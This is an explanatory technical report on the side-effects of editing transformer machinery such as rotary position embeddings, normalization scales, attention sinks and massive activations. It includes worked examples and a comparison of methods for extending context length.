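# Side-effects of editing the non-semantic machinery of neural networks

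## What is the non-semantic machinery of a network, and how is it edited?

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these to correct the network's errors on many examples. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017.

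A transformer turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, have matched many directions in the space of those vectors to concepts such as positive sentiment or refusal. Other parts of the network have no obvious subject matter. They encode how far apart two words are (position), keep the vectors at a workable size (scale), set how narrowly attention is focused on a few earlier words (attention sharpness), and pick the next token from the final probabilities (token choice). These parts make up the network's non-semantic machinery, or machinery for short.

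In this report, an edit is a deliberate change to the machinery of a trained model, with or without further training. Engineers and researchers make edits to let a model handle longer texts, to vary its output, or to make it easier to analyse. They often expect its knowledge and behaviour to stay the same. A side-effect is any unintended change in the model's capability or behaviour.

### One token's path through a transformer

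*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The correct next word is "Seattle", and the model has to produce it from the vector of the last token, "downtown".

The calculation begins with a table lookup. The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the row for "downtown" becomes the starting value of that token's residual stream. This is a running vector to which every layer adds its output. At any depth, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream is simply the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. For layer $l$:

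$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Modern transformers normalize the stream before each attention or feed-forward step, according to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The older method is LayerNorm:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own $n$ entries, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters with one value per entry, or channel. The multiplier $\gamma$ is the normalization scale. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and divided by the root mean square instead:

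$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and RMSNorm turns it into (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). Doubling all four entries changes neither result, but adding 10 to each changes the RMSNorm result and not the LayerNorm one. Zhang and Sennrich guessed that networks don't need their normalization to be unaffected by such shifts, and in their tests RMSNorm gave comparable quality while cutting running time by 7 to 64 percent. Models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm.

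Next comes attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each normalized vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The model scores the query of token $i$ against the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and the softmax function turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

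The raw scores $s_{ij}$ are the attention logits, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is the weighted average of the values, and another matrix maps this average back into the residual stream. This is how information about the Space Needle can reach the vector for "downtown". A layer runs many such units, called heads, in parallel. Dividing all the logits by an extra number, the attention temperature, controls how concentrated the weights are, with a lower temperature putting more weight on fewer tokens. Because the weights must sum to one, some weight falls on tokens with nothing relevant to fetch, often the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink.

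Nothing in the score so far depends on word order. The same query and key give the same logit whether they are one token apart or a thousand. The most common remedy is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates. Each pair $(x, y)$ can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and RoPE turns the arrow for the token at position $i$ through the angle $i\omega$:

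$$(x,\;y)\;\rightarrow\;(x\cos i\omega - y\sin i\omega,\;\; x\sin i\omega + y\cos i\omega)$$

The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Turning an arrow doesn't change its length, but turning the query by $i\omega$ and the key by $j\omega$ changes the angle between them by $(i-j)\omega$. So the tokens' positions affect the score only through the distance between the tokens.

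Each pair has its own speed $\omega$. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, in which the fastest pair turns 1 radian per token and the slowest about 1/10,000 of a radian. If a query arrow and a key arrow both start at (1, 0), the pair contributes $\cos((i-j)\omega)$ to the dot product. At the fastest speed, the contributions at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99, so the contribution changes a lot from one position to the next. At the slowest speed, it is still 0.995 at a distance of a thousand tokens.

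After attention, the feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the normalized vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the output to the stream. Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts such as the Space Needle's location largely to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

When the last layer has finished, a final normalization and the unembedding matrix convert the stream for "downtown" into one number per vocabulary token, the output logits $z$. A second softmax turns these into probabilities, usually with a sampling temperature $T$:

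$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of $T=1$ gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the temperature to $T=2$ flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and lowering it to $T=0.5$ sharpens them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The program then either samples a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. It appends the token to the text and runs the calculation again.

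### Editing machinery and editing concepts

Most published work on editing models is about editing concepts, for example by adding a steering vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The model wrote a declaration of love.

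Another method rewrites a stored fact. To move the Space Needle to Paris, Meng and colleagues replaced one feed-forward matrix $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where $k_*$ is the vector that the layer computes for "Space Needle" and $\Lambda$ supplies the correction that makes the layer's output favour "Paris". The matrix $C$ summarizes the vectors that ordinary Wikipedia text produces at the same point, and it keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small.

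A concept edit has a subject, so the tester knows roughly what should and shouldn't change. Meng and colleagues checked "specificity", the edited model's accuracy on an unrelated fact. *SCAN* (2026), a later work on repeated fact editing, uses "locality" for the requirement that predictions outside the edit's scope stay the same. Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings and confirmed that the model predicted sentences about other things as well as before.

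Editing one concept can still change other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models and scored each on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on another in 33 to 50 percent of the pairs they tested, while steering in random directions barely changed the scores. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

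Changing machinery such as a rotation speed or $\gamma$ affects every token of every text, so the tester has no obvious class of unrelated inputs to use as a check.

Researchers have often set the machinery aside. Elhage and colleagues ignored layer normalization in their equations and counted this among their more superficial simplifications. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, left out position embedding as well, explaining in a footnote that "they will not affect our discussion". Such omissions are sensible in an introduction, but the line between semantic and non-semantic parts is a working assumption. Later sections will test it with evidence, and there are already two reasons to doubt that the line is sharp.

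The scale $\gamma$ multiplies each channel, and the next matrix multiplies the result, so folding $\gamma$ into that matrix leaves the outputs unchanged. Whether a given number belongs to the "scale" or to the weights that detect a concept is therefore partly a matter of convention.

The other reason comes from RoPE. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found some heads that use the fast pairs to attend purely by position, for instance always to the previous token. But most of the length of the queries and keys was in the slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. Length alone can't confirm this, because it only limits how much a pair can affect a score and doesn't show what the pair encodes.

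### Three kinds of edit

The simplest edits change a run-time setting and no stored parameters. Users commonly raise the sampling temperature, for example, to get more varied drafts of a story than greedy decoding gives. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) slowed some of the RoPE rotations, which encode position, and adjusted the attention temperature. One variant more than doubled the usable context, the length of text a model can take in, without further training.

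Other edits overwrite learned parameters. One example is folding $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring weights, which makes the network easier to analyse because fewer separate operations remain. Exact folding cannot have side-effects, since the network still computes the same function. Multiplying $\gamma$ by some other number without a compensating change elsewhere can change that function, so it can have side-effects.

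The most drastic edits replace or delete a component, then recalibrate the model with a short period of further training so that the remaining weights can adapt. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed RoPE from trained models to lengthen their context. In one run, they trained a model with RoPE for 14,000 steps and without it for another 2,000, and its loss matched that of a model trained with RoPE for all 16,000.

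In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm to make networks easier to analyze. Folding could not remove it, because its divisor $\sigma$ depends on the input. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time with training in between, after finding that removing all the steps at once broke the model irreparably.

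These kinds can overlap. Peng and colleagues, for example, changed the settings and then trained the model on less than about 0.1 percent of the original amount of data. When an edit includes training, it is hard to tell which effects come from the other changes, because the extra training can itself help or harm the model.

### Measuring side-effects

The commonest measure is cross-entropy loss, the model's average surprise at the true next token over $N$ tokens of text:

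$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(\text{true token}_t), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. For GPT-2 Small, the smallest model that Baroni and colleagues edited, the loss on held-out web text fell from 3.10 before the edit to 3.08 after it, or from a perplexity of 22.2 to 21.8. They gave an unedited copy the same number of training steps, and its loss fell to 3.01, about 0.07 lower than the edited model's.

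Benchmark accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right on a fixed test, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU. A change in accuracy shows only the net effect of an edit, so an edit that makes a model miss five questions it used to get right and corrects five wrong answers leaves the score unchanged.

Calibration error measures whether a model's confidence matches its success rate. The usual recipe groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. A model with twenty answers might go like this:

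1. Ten answers at 90% confidence, seven correct: the gap is 0.20.
2. Ten answers at 60% confidence, six correct: the gap is 0.
3. Calibration error before the edit: ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.
4. After the edit, the first ten answers come at 99% confidence and the same seven are correct: the gap is 0.29.
5. Calibration error after the edit: ½ × 0.29 + ½ × 0 = 0.145.

Accuracy is 13 out of 20 both times.

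Real models show the same kind of split between measures. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 fact edits to a Qwen model by light fine-tuning. MMLU accuracy stayed at 0.6275, while perplexity rose from 9.80 to 28.96. Random changes of the same size left perplexity at 9.90, so size alone does not explain the rise. As a stress test, Anand then gave the model retrieved documents that contradicted one another about unedited facts, and its accuracy fell from 0.592 to 0.471.

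## Why would an edit that touches no concept change behaviour?

If the size of a change alone doesn't explain the damage Anand measured, its location must matter too. Editing a component that controls position, scale or attention sharpness could affect behaviour in four ways. The other weights may work only with the original component. The component acts on every token, so a small error recurs throughout the network. It may also carry information it wasn't designed to carry. And it may sit where activations are so large that small changes matter.

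### Co-adaptation

Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so each comes to suit the components around it. If an engineer then replaces one component, the other weights are still suited to the old one. This dependence is called co-adaptation. RoPE gives an example simple enough to work out by hand.

Barbero and colleagues proved that an attention head with RoPE can attend to the previous token, as heads they found in Gemma 7B do, and that a head with no positional encoding can't. In their construction, before RoPE rotates them, all keys are the same vector and all queries are that vector rotated back by one token. For a pair of coordinates that rotates 1 radian per token, the contribution to the score at distance $d$ is then $\cos(d-1)$, which peaks at the previous token. Gemma's previous-token heads closely resemble this construction.

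Now suppose an engineer halves the speed to fit a longer text. The backward turn of 1 radian comes from the learned weights, so it stays the same, and the contribution becomes $\cos(d/2-1)$:

| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 |
| Half speed | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The pair now favours the token two places back, and much less sharply, although the engineer changed none of the learned weights.

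*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a broader dependence of this kind in Llama 3 8B and checked it in two other models. In a typical head, the keys form one tight cluster and the queries form another, pointing roughly away from each other, so most query–key products are negative. The attention sink's key vector is very short, so its product with any query is close to zero. This is higher than most of the other products, so the sink receives most of the attention by default.

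Within the training length, RoPE pushes these clusters further apart, although it turns every vector by a different amount and so should scatter them. The learned weights place the clusters so that the rotation has this effect, and the average query–key product falls even lower than it would without RoPE. Past the training length (about 8,000 tokens for Llama and Gemma, 2,000 for OLMo), the product starts to rise, the clusters overlap, and ordinary keys begin to score higher than the sink. A longer text exposes the trained weights to unfamiliar rotations in much the same way as an edit would.

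Wertheimer and colleagues go further and argue that the sink's failure is why models generally break down on long texts. Their evidence is less direct. They trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with fast rotations on only some channels, which should keep the clusters apart, and these models handled long inputs better. This is what we would expect if they are right, but the change could have helped for other reasons.

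A model whose weights have co-adapted with a removed component should recover after retraining, as Gelberg and colleagues' model did after they removed RoPE. If the model had needed RoPE itself, retraining the other weights would not have been enough.

### Reach

An edit to machinery affects every token, and can do so at many points in the network. Llama 2 7B has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, each preceded by an RMSNorm, and one more RMSNorm before the unembedding. Changing the normalization formula therefore changes the calculation for each token 65 times.

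An error that one block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it. If an edit causes a one-unit error in each of a model's 64 blocks, and the errors all point in the same direction, they add up to 64 units. If their directions are unrelated, the total is about 8 units, the square root of 64. Because the edit makes the same change in every block, its errors may well share a direction, but that is a guess for any particular edit.

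Wertheimer and colleagues give some evidence that a single cause, RoPE, disturbed heads throughout the network at once. They measured how far each head's keys and queries spread along their main direction. RoPE reduced that spread in every head they plotted, and the spread fell faster past the training length. This doesn't show that the errors compound from layer to layer, and normalization partly counteracts compounding. If an edit only makes the whole residual stream 5 percent larger, the next RMSNorm removes the increase.

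The failure of Baroni and colleagues' attempt to remove every LayerNorm step at once is also suggestive, but co-adaptation predicts it too.

### Hidden content

RoPE nominally encodes position, and Su and colleagues justified it partly by arguing that it makes attention fade with distance. Barbero and colleagues showed that this fading depends on the query and key starting out aligned. For random queries and keys, the average attention score is zero at every distance. If fading were RoPE's only effect, slowing the rotations would only make attention fade more slowly.

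The researchers propose that the fast pairs handle position and the slow pairs handle meaning. A query and key that match in the slow pairs still match at almost any distance. One head in Gemma 7B seems to combine the two roles. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The fast pairs pick out the previous position, and the researchers believe that a band of slow pairs makes the head attend to the marker by default.

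To test the idea, they trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch with some of the pairs left unrotated. The slow pairs should be able to do without rotation if they carry meaning, and they could:

| Pairs left unrotated | Perplexity, Wiki data | Perplexity, FlanV2 data |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
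| Slowest three quarters | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| All | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The test is weaker evidence for the division of labour than it first looks. Positional heads supposedly need the fastest pairs, yet leaving the fastest quarter unrotated did slight harm on one dataset and none on the other. These models also learned from the start without the missing rotations, so editing the slow pairs of a finished model could have quite different effects.

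Normalization also has a hidden function, and here the evidence is stronger. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a group of neurons (a neuron here is one entry in the middle vector of a feed-forward layer) that have large output weights, yet what they add to the stream barely affects any particular token's logit. Training usually penalizes large weights, so weights that stay large probably do something useful.

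The researchers call them entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. They control the model's confidence as follows:

1. In the last layer, the neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream.
2. The vector lies in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.
3. The added vector raises the stream's standard deviation $\sigma$, and the final LayerNorm divides by $\sigma$.
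4. The rest of the stream shrinks, so the differences between the logits shrink and the probabilities flatten.

Ignoring the bias $\beta$, doubling $\sigma$ halves every logit, as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 does. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change.

To test whether the effect goes through $\sigma$, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once letting $\sigma$ change and once holding it fixed. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, holding $\sigma$ fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including models as large as Llama 2 7B.

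Another experiment shows that entropy neurons limit the model's confidence. Researchers gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. The model becomes very confident during the repeat, and when they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its first-pass average there, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to a further 70 percent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

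An edit that holds $\sigma$ constant would block this route. A later section examines this effect in models without LayerNorm. The damage would be more likely to show up in calibration error than in accuracy.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

A matrix multiplication multiplies weights by activations and adds up the results. Shifting a weight by 0.001 changes the output by 0.001 times the activation it multiplies. The same shift therefore has a larger effect where activations are large, and in most language models a few are enormous.

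Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values above 2,600 in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, where the median size was 0.2. There are often fewer than ten of these massive activations among tens of millions of values. In this model they occur in two fixed channels, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the second layer and last until the thirtieth of 32.

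The same tokens are attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30 percent of their attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads did, and instruction tuning barely changed that share. It was still 91 percent when the input was a string of random tokens, but dropped to zero when the input was one token repeated, because every position then had the same massive activations and the attention spread out among them.

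Sinks appear to let heads do nothing when there is nothing relevant to fetch. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is unusually small, so attending to it adds little to the stream. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which doesn't force the attention weights to sum to one, no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. Sun, Chen and colleagues add that the sinks' contribution is nearly the same for every token, so it acts as a fixed bias. When they gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value to supply such a bias directly, the model trained equally well without forming massive activations.

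*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two phenomena connect in the Llama and Qwen families. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward blocks amplify strongly. More than 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary develop a massive activation when placed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the abrupt onset of these activations to one layer, and links it to that layer's normalization and weights.

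RMSNorm then turns the massive activation into a signal that heads can use. In Llama 2 7B, the two channels hold about 2,500 and −1,500 at the first token. If the other 4,094 entries are about 0.5 in size, the root mean square is about 46, and dividing by it gives 55, −33 and thousands of entries near 0.01. Almost nothing of the token's identity remains, so the heads receive nearly the same vector whatever the first word was, and their weights can direct spare attention to it.

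The normalization scale $\gamma$ is therefore a sensitive place to edit. Raising it by 1 percent on the largest channel moves the normalized vector by 0.55, fifty times the size of an ordinary entry. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers set unusually large normalization weights in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B to zero, and performance collapsed. In Llama 2 13B the weight belonged to channel 2100, one of the two with massive activations.

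But not every later step magnifies a change. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key vectors are shorter than those of other tokens, so the key matrix must shrink the large values in that token's activations. The attention sink depends on the angle between its key and the queries, so a change that doesn't alter this angle may have little effect.

The scales also help determine which other tokens become sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of full stops and line breaks are nearly parallel to the early $\gamma$ vectors. These tokens therefore have unusually large vectors after normalization, attend mostly to themselves, and go through the same amplification as a first token. Editing $\gamma$ in an early layer could plausibly change which tokens become sinks.

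Sun, Chen and colleagues also changed the massive activations themselves, at the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B made perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69 to 37 percent. Both scores stayed almost the same when the four were set to their average values instead, or when four ordinary activations were zeroed. In the example above, removing the two large entries cuts the root mean square from 46 to 0.5, so every other entry comes out of RMSNorm about ninety times larger than before.

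### Did normalization cause the collapse in the critical-neuron study?

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a similar fragility and argue that normalization was not responsible. They added noise to a model's input, ranked its neurons by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero, starting with the most changed, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing three neurons was enough.

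Llama 3.2 1B has four critical neurons, and only zeroing all four severely damaged the model. Its normal perplexity is 17.9. Zeroing any one of the neurons raised it to 18.5 at most, zeroing any three raised it to 24.9 at most, and zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

Qin and colleagues checked whether a numerical or normalization problem caused the collapse. It was the same at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors. They also report that the RMSNorm values changed by exactly zero on average. This is hard to interpret, because RMSNorm divides by a number computed from the activations, and that number should change at least slightly when the activations change so much. They may have measured RMSNorm's learned scales instead, which masking neurons can't affect.

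For the last check, they removed normalization from Llama 3.2 1B one layer at a time and masked the four neurons again. Perplexity still reached between 67,000 and 3.8 million. But each test left normalization in the other layers, and the results don't include the same removals with the neurons intact. The check therefore shows that no single layer's normalization is necessary for the collapse, but it doesn't rule out that normalization plays a part.

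Another of their experiments suggests that it does. In Llama 3.3 70B, halving the critical activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, while zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. Massive activations would produce this pattern when they pass through RMSNorm. If 2,500 and −1,500 become 1,250 and −750, the divisor halves too, so the normalized values are still 55 and −33. The critical neurons also tend to be in the outputs of feed-forward layers near the two ends of the network, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the blocks that create massive activations and later cancel them.

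The match is imperfect, since cutting the activations to 30 percent raised perplexity to 2,194, when by the simple arithmetic it should hardly have changed. Qin and colleagues leave the question of a link to attention sinks for future work. Still, it seems more likely than not that their neurons and the massive activations are largely the same phenomenon.

### Is the machinery only a training aid?

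Much of this machinery plausibly matters only while a model is learning. During training, a signal called the gradient passes backwards through the network and determines how each weight changes. Every later token attends to the sink, so the sink collects gradients from all of them. The gradient that RMSNorm passes back is inversely proportional to the token's root mean square, so it is about ninety times smaller at a token with a value of 46 than at one with 0.5.

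*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes on these grounds that massive activations regulate gradients during training. It argues that their size has a limited direct role when the model is running, because every block works on normalized input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a supporting test, in which weakening the gradients through attention's values suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. A trained model receives no gradients, so massive activations would have nothing left to regulate.

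Sun, Canziani and colleagues also showed that models can learn without either phenomenon. They trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch on 100 billion tokens:

| Variant | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
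| Loss counted only from about position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalization removed most of the massive activations but left the attention sinks. The gate, which lets an attention head turn down its output directly, removed both. Training the model only on predictions that follow a long stretch of text removed most of the sinks but made the massive activations ten times larger. Perplexity stayed the same or improved in all three cases, so a good language model needs neither phenomenon.

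But a model trained without massive activations is different from one that had them removed after training. Zeroing four numbers in Llama 2 7B was catastrophic because the other weights had adapted to those numbers during training. The training-aid view is most convincing when the model is recalibrated after the edit, as it was when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm and Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE. Even then, a good loss doesn't guarantee that the model has kept every function of the removed part. Entropy neurons, for example, use the final LayerNorm to adjust confidence whenever the finished model runs.

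## What does stretching positional encodings to fit longer texts cost?

Language models usually fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on long passages from books. The model had been trained on texts of at most 2,048 tokens, and beyond that length its perplexity rose from 7.2 to more than 1,000. Such a model can't answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is only 100 tokens earlier, at position 2,900.

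Training a new model on long texts is expensive, so engineers often slow the RoPE rotations of a trained model until even the longest distance produces only angles the model saw in training. This edit, called RoPE scaling, changes a few dozen numbers and can keep perplexity low. But even with low perplexity, the model may make little use of the added text, and the slower rotations also affect short texts that it used to handle well.

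### Which angles are new to the model?

Consider an attention head of size 64 with the usual RoPE base of 10,000. It has 32 coordinate pairs. If we number them from $m=0$ (the fastest) to $m=31$ (the slowest), their speeds in radians per token are

$$\omega_m = 10{,}000^{-2m/64}$$

Over 2,048 tokens, pair 0 makes about 326 turns, while pair 31 turns only about 16 degrees. A pair completes at least one turn if $2{,}048\,\omega_m \ge 2\pi$, which holds for pairs 0 to 20 but not for the other 11.

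Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, give a general formula. For head size $d$, base $b$ and training length $L$, the number of pairs that complete a turn is

$$\left\lceil \frac{d}{2}\,\log_b \frac{L}{2\pi} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the head above, this gives 21. With a training length of 32,000 it gives 30, leaving two pairs that never complete a turn. (Gelberg and colleagues put that number at five or more, which doesn't match the formula.)

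A pair that has completed a full turn has already produced every possible angle, so a longer text produces new angles only in pairs that have not. Pair 21, for example, turns through at most 4.86 radians in 2,048 tokens, which is less than a full turn, but through 9.71 radians in 4,096.

Llama 2 has a head size of 128 and a training length of 4,096, so 18 of its 64 pairs never complete a turn. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it with various bases and found that, at long distances, the attention scores from the 46 faster pairs stayed fairly stable while those from the 18 slower pairs varied widely. Perplexity rose at about the text length their theory predicted, which is good evidence that the slow pairs cause much of the trouble.

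### Three ways to slow the rotations

Let $f$ be the new text length divided by the training length. Each method multiplies the speed $\omega_m$ by a factor $c_m$, which differs between methods.

Position interpolation, the method of Chen and colleagues, slows every pair equally:

$$c_m = \frac{1}{f}$$

They describe it as shrinking the positions, so that for $f=2$ the token at position 4,000 is treated as if it were at position 2,000. Since the angle is the position times the speed, this is the same as halving the speed.

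NTK-aware scaling, which began as a Reddit post in 2023, leaves the fastest pair alone and slows the slowest pair by the full factor. Peng and colleagues derive it as a change of base. Raising the base from $b$ to $b'$ multiplies the speed of pair $m$ by $(b'/b)^{-2m/d}$. This is 1 for pair 0, as required. The slowest pair is $m = d/2-1$, so its multiplier is $(b'/b)^{-(d-2)/d}$, and setting this equal to $1/f$ gives

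$$b' = b\,f^{\,d/(d-2)}, \qquad c_m = f^{-2m/(d-2)}$$

For the example head and $f=2$, the base rises from 10,000 to about 20,450.

YaRN, the method of Peng and colleagues, sets each multiplier by the number of turns $r_m = L\omega_m/2\pi$ that the pair makes in training:

$$c_m = \kappa_m + \frac{1-\kappa_m}{f}, \qquad \kappa_m = \begin{cases}0 & r_m<1\\ (r_m-1)/31 & 1\le r_m\le 32\\ 1 & r_m>32\end{cases}$$

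Pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their speed, pairs that make less than one turn slow down by the full factor, and the rest slow down by less than that. The limits of 1 and 32 are values that worked well for Llama models. YaRN also sharpens attention slightly, which a later section covers.

For $f=2$, the multipliers in the example head are:

| Pair | Turns in 2,048 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
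|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Position interpolation also slows the fast pairs, which would misdirect previous-token heads, as in the earlier example. The other methods largely avoid this, but NTK-aware scaling leaves pair 21 too fast. At 4,096 tokens, the pair's angle reaches 6.07 radians, still beyond the 4.86 radians it reached in training.

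Peng and colleagues measured both problems in LLaMA 7B without any fine-tuning. On ten long mathematical documents, the unedited model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 4.05. The scaled models gave:

| Factor $f$ | Position interpolation, 2,048 tokens | NTK-aware, 2,048 tokens | YaRN, 2,048 tokens | NTK-aware, full new length | YaRN, full new length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.36 | 4.08 | 4.07 | 5.97 | 3.67 |
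| 4 | 7.09 | 4.27 | 4.19 | over 10 | 3.65 |
| 8 | over 10 | 4.64 | 4.37 | over 10 | 3.33 |
| 16 | over 100 | 5.23 | 4.61 | over 10 | 3.45 |

YaRN is clearly the best of the three here, but its perplexity at the original length gets worse with every increase in the factor.

Pair 21 shows how stretching can affect a short text. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, well within the training length, its angle is 2.37 radians. Halving its rotation speed reduces the angle to 1.19 radians and changes the cosine from −0.72 to 0.38. If a query and a key start out aligned in this pair, the pair now raises their attention score at that distance instead of lowering it. The slowest pair's cosine hardly changes, going from 0.991 to 0.998. At this distance, then, most of the disturbance among the slow pairs comes from the faster of them.

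Gelberg and colleagues argue that no scaling method can avoid such shifts. Keeping the angle of a slow pair within the range seen in training requires a multiplier of $1/f$ or less, and any multiplier below 1 changes the angles at distances the model has already learned to use. The argument is sound for a fixed factor and unchanged weights, but it doesn't establish how much the shifts matter or whether further training can repair them.

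### Why does perplexity miss lost retrieval?

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a short fact (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask the model for it. Gelberg and colleagues ran this test on a model scaled with YaRN, without fine-tuning, using texts up to twice its training length. For comparison, they cropped the text to the training length and gave it to the original model. In both cases, perplexity held steady but the model failed to retrieve needles far from the question. The scaled model behaved much as if the distant text had been cropped.

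They traced this to different effects on different heads. In a small Qwen model with YaRN at $f=2$, a head that attends by position kept nearly the same average attention pattern. In a head that attends by content, the last token's attention shifted substantially among the tokens around the needle. This fits the different roles that Barbero and colleagues proposed for fast and slow pairs, although one head of each type is weak evidence.

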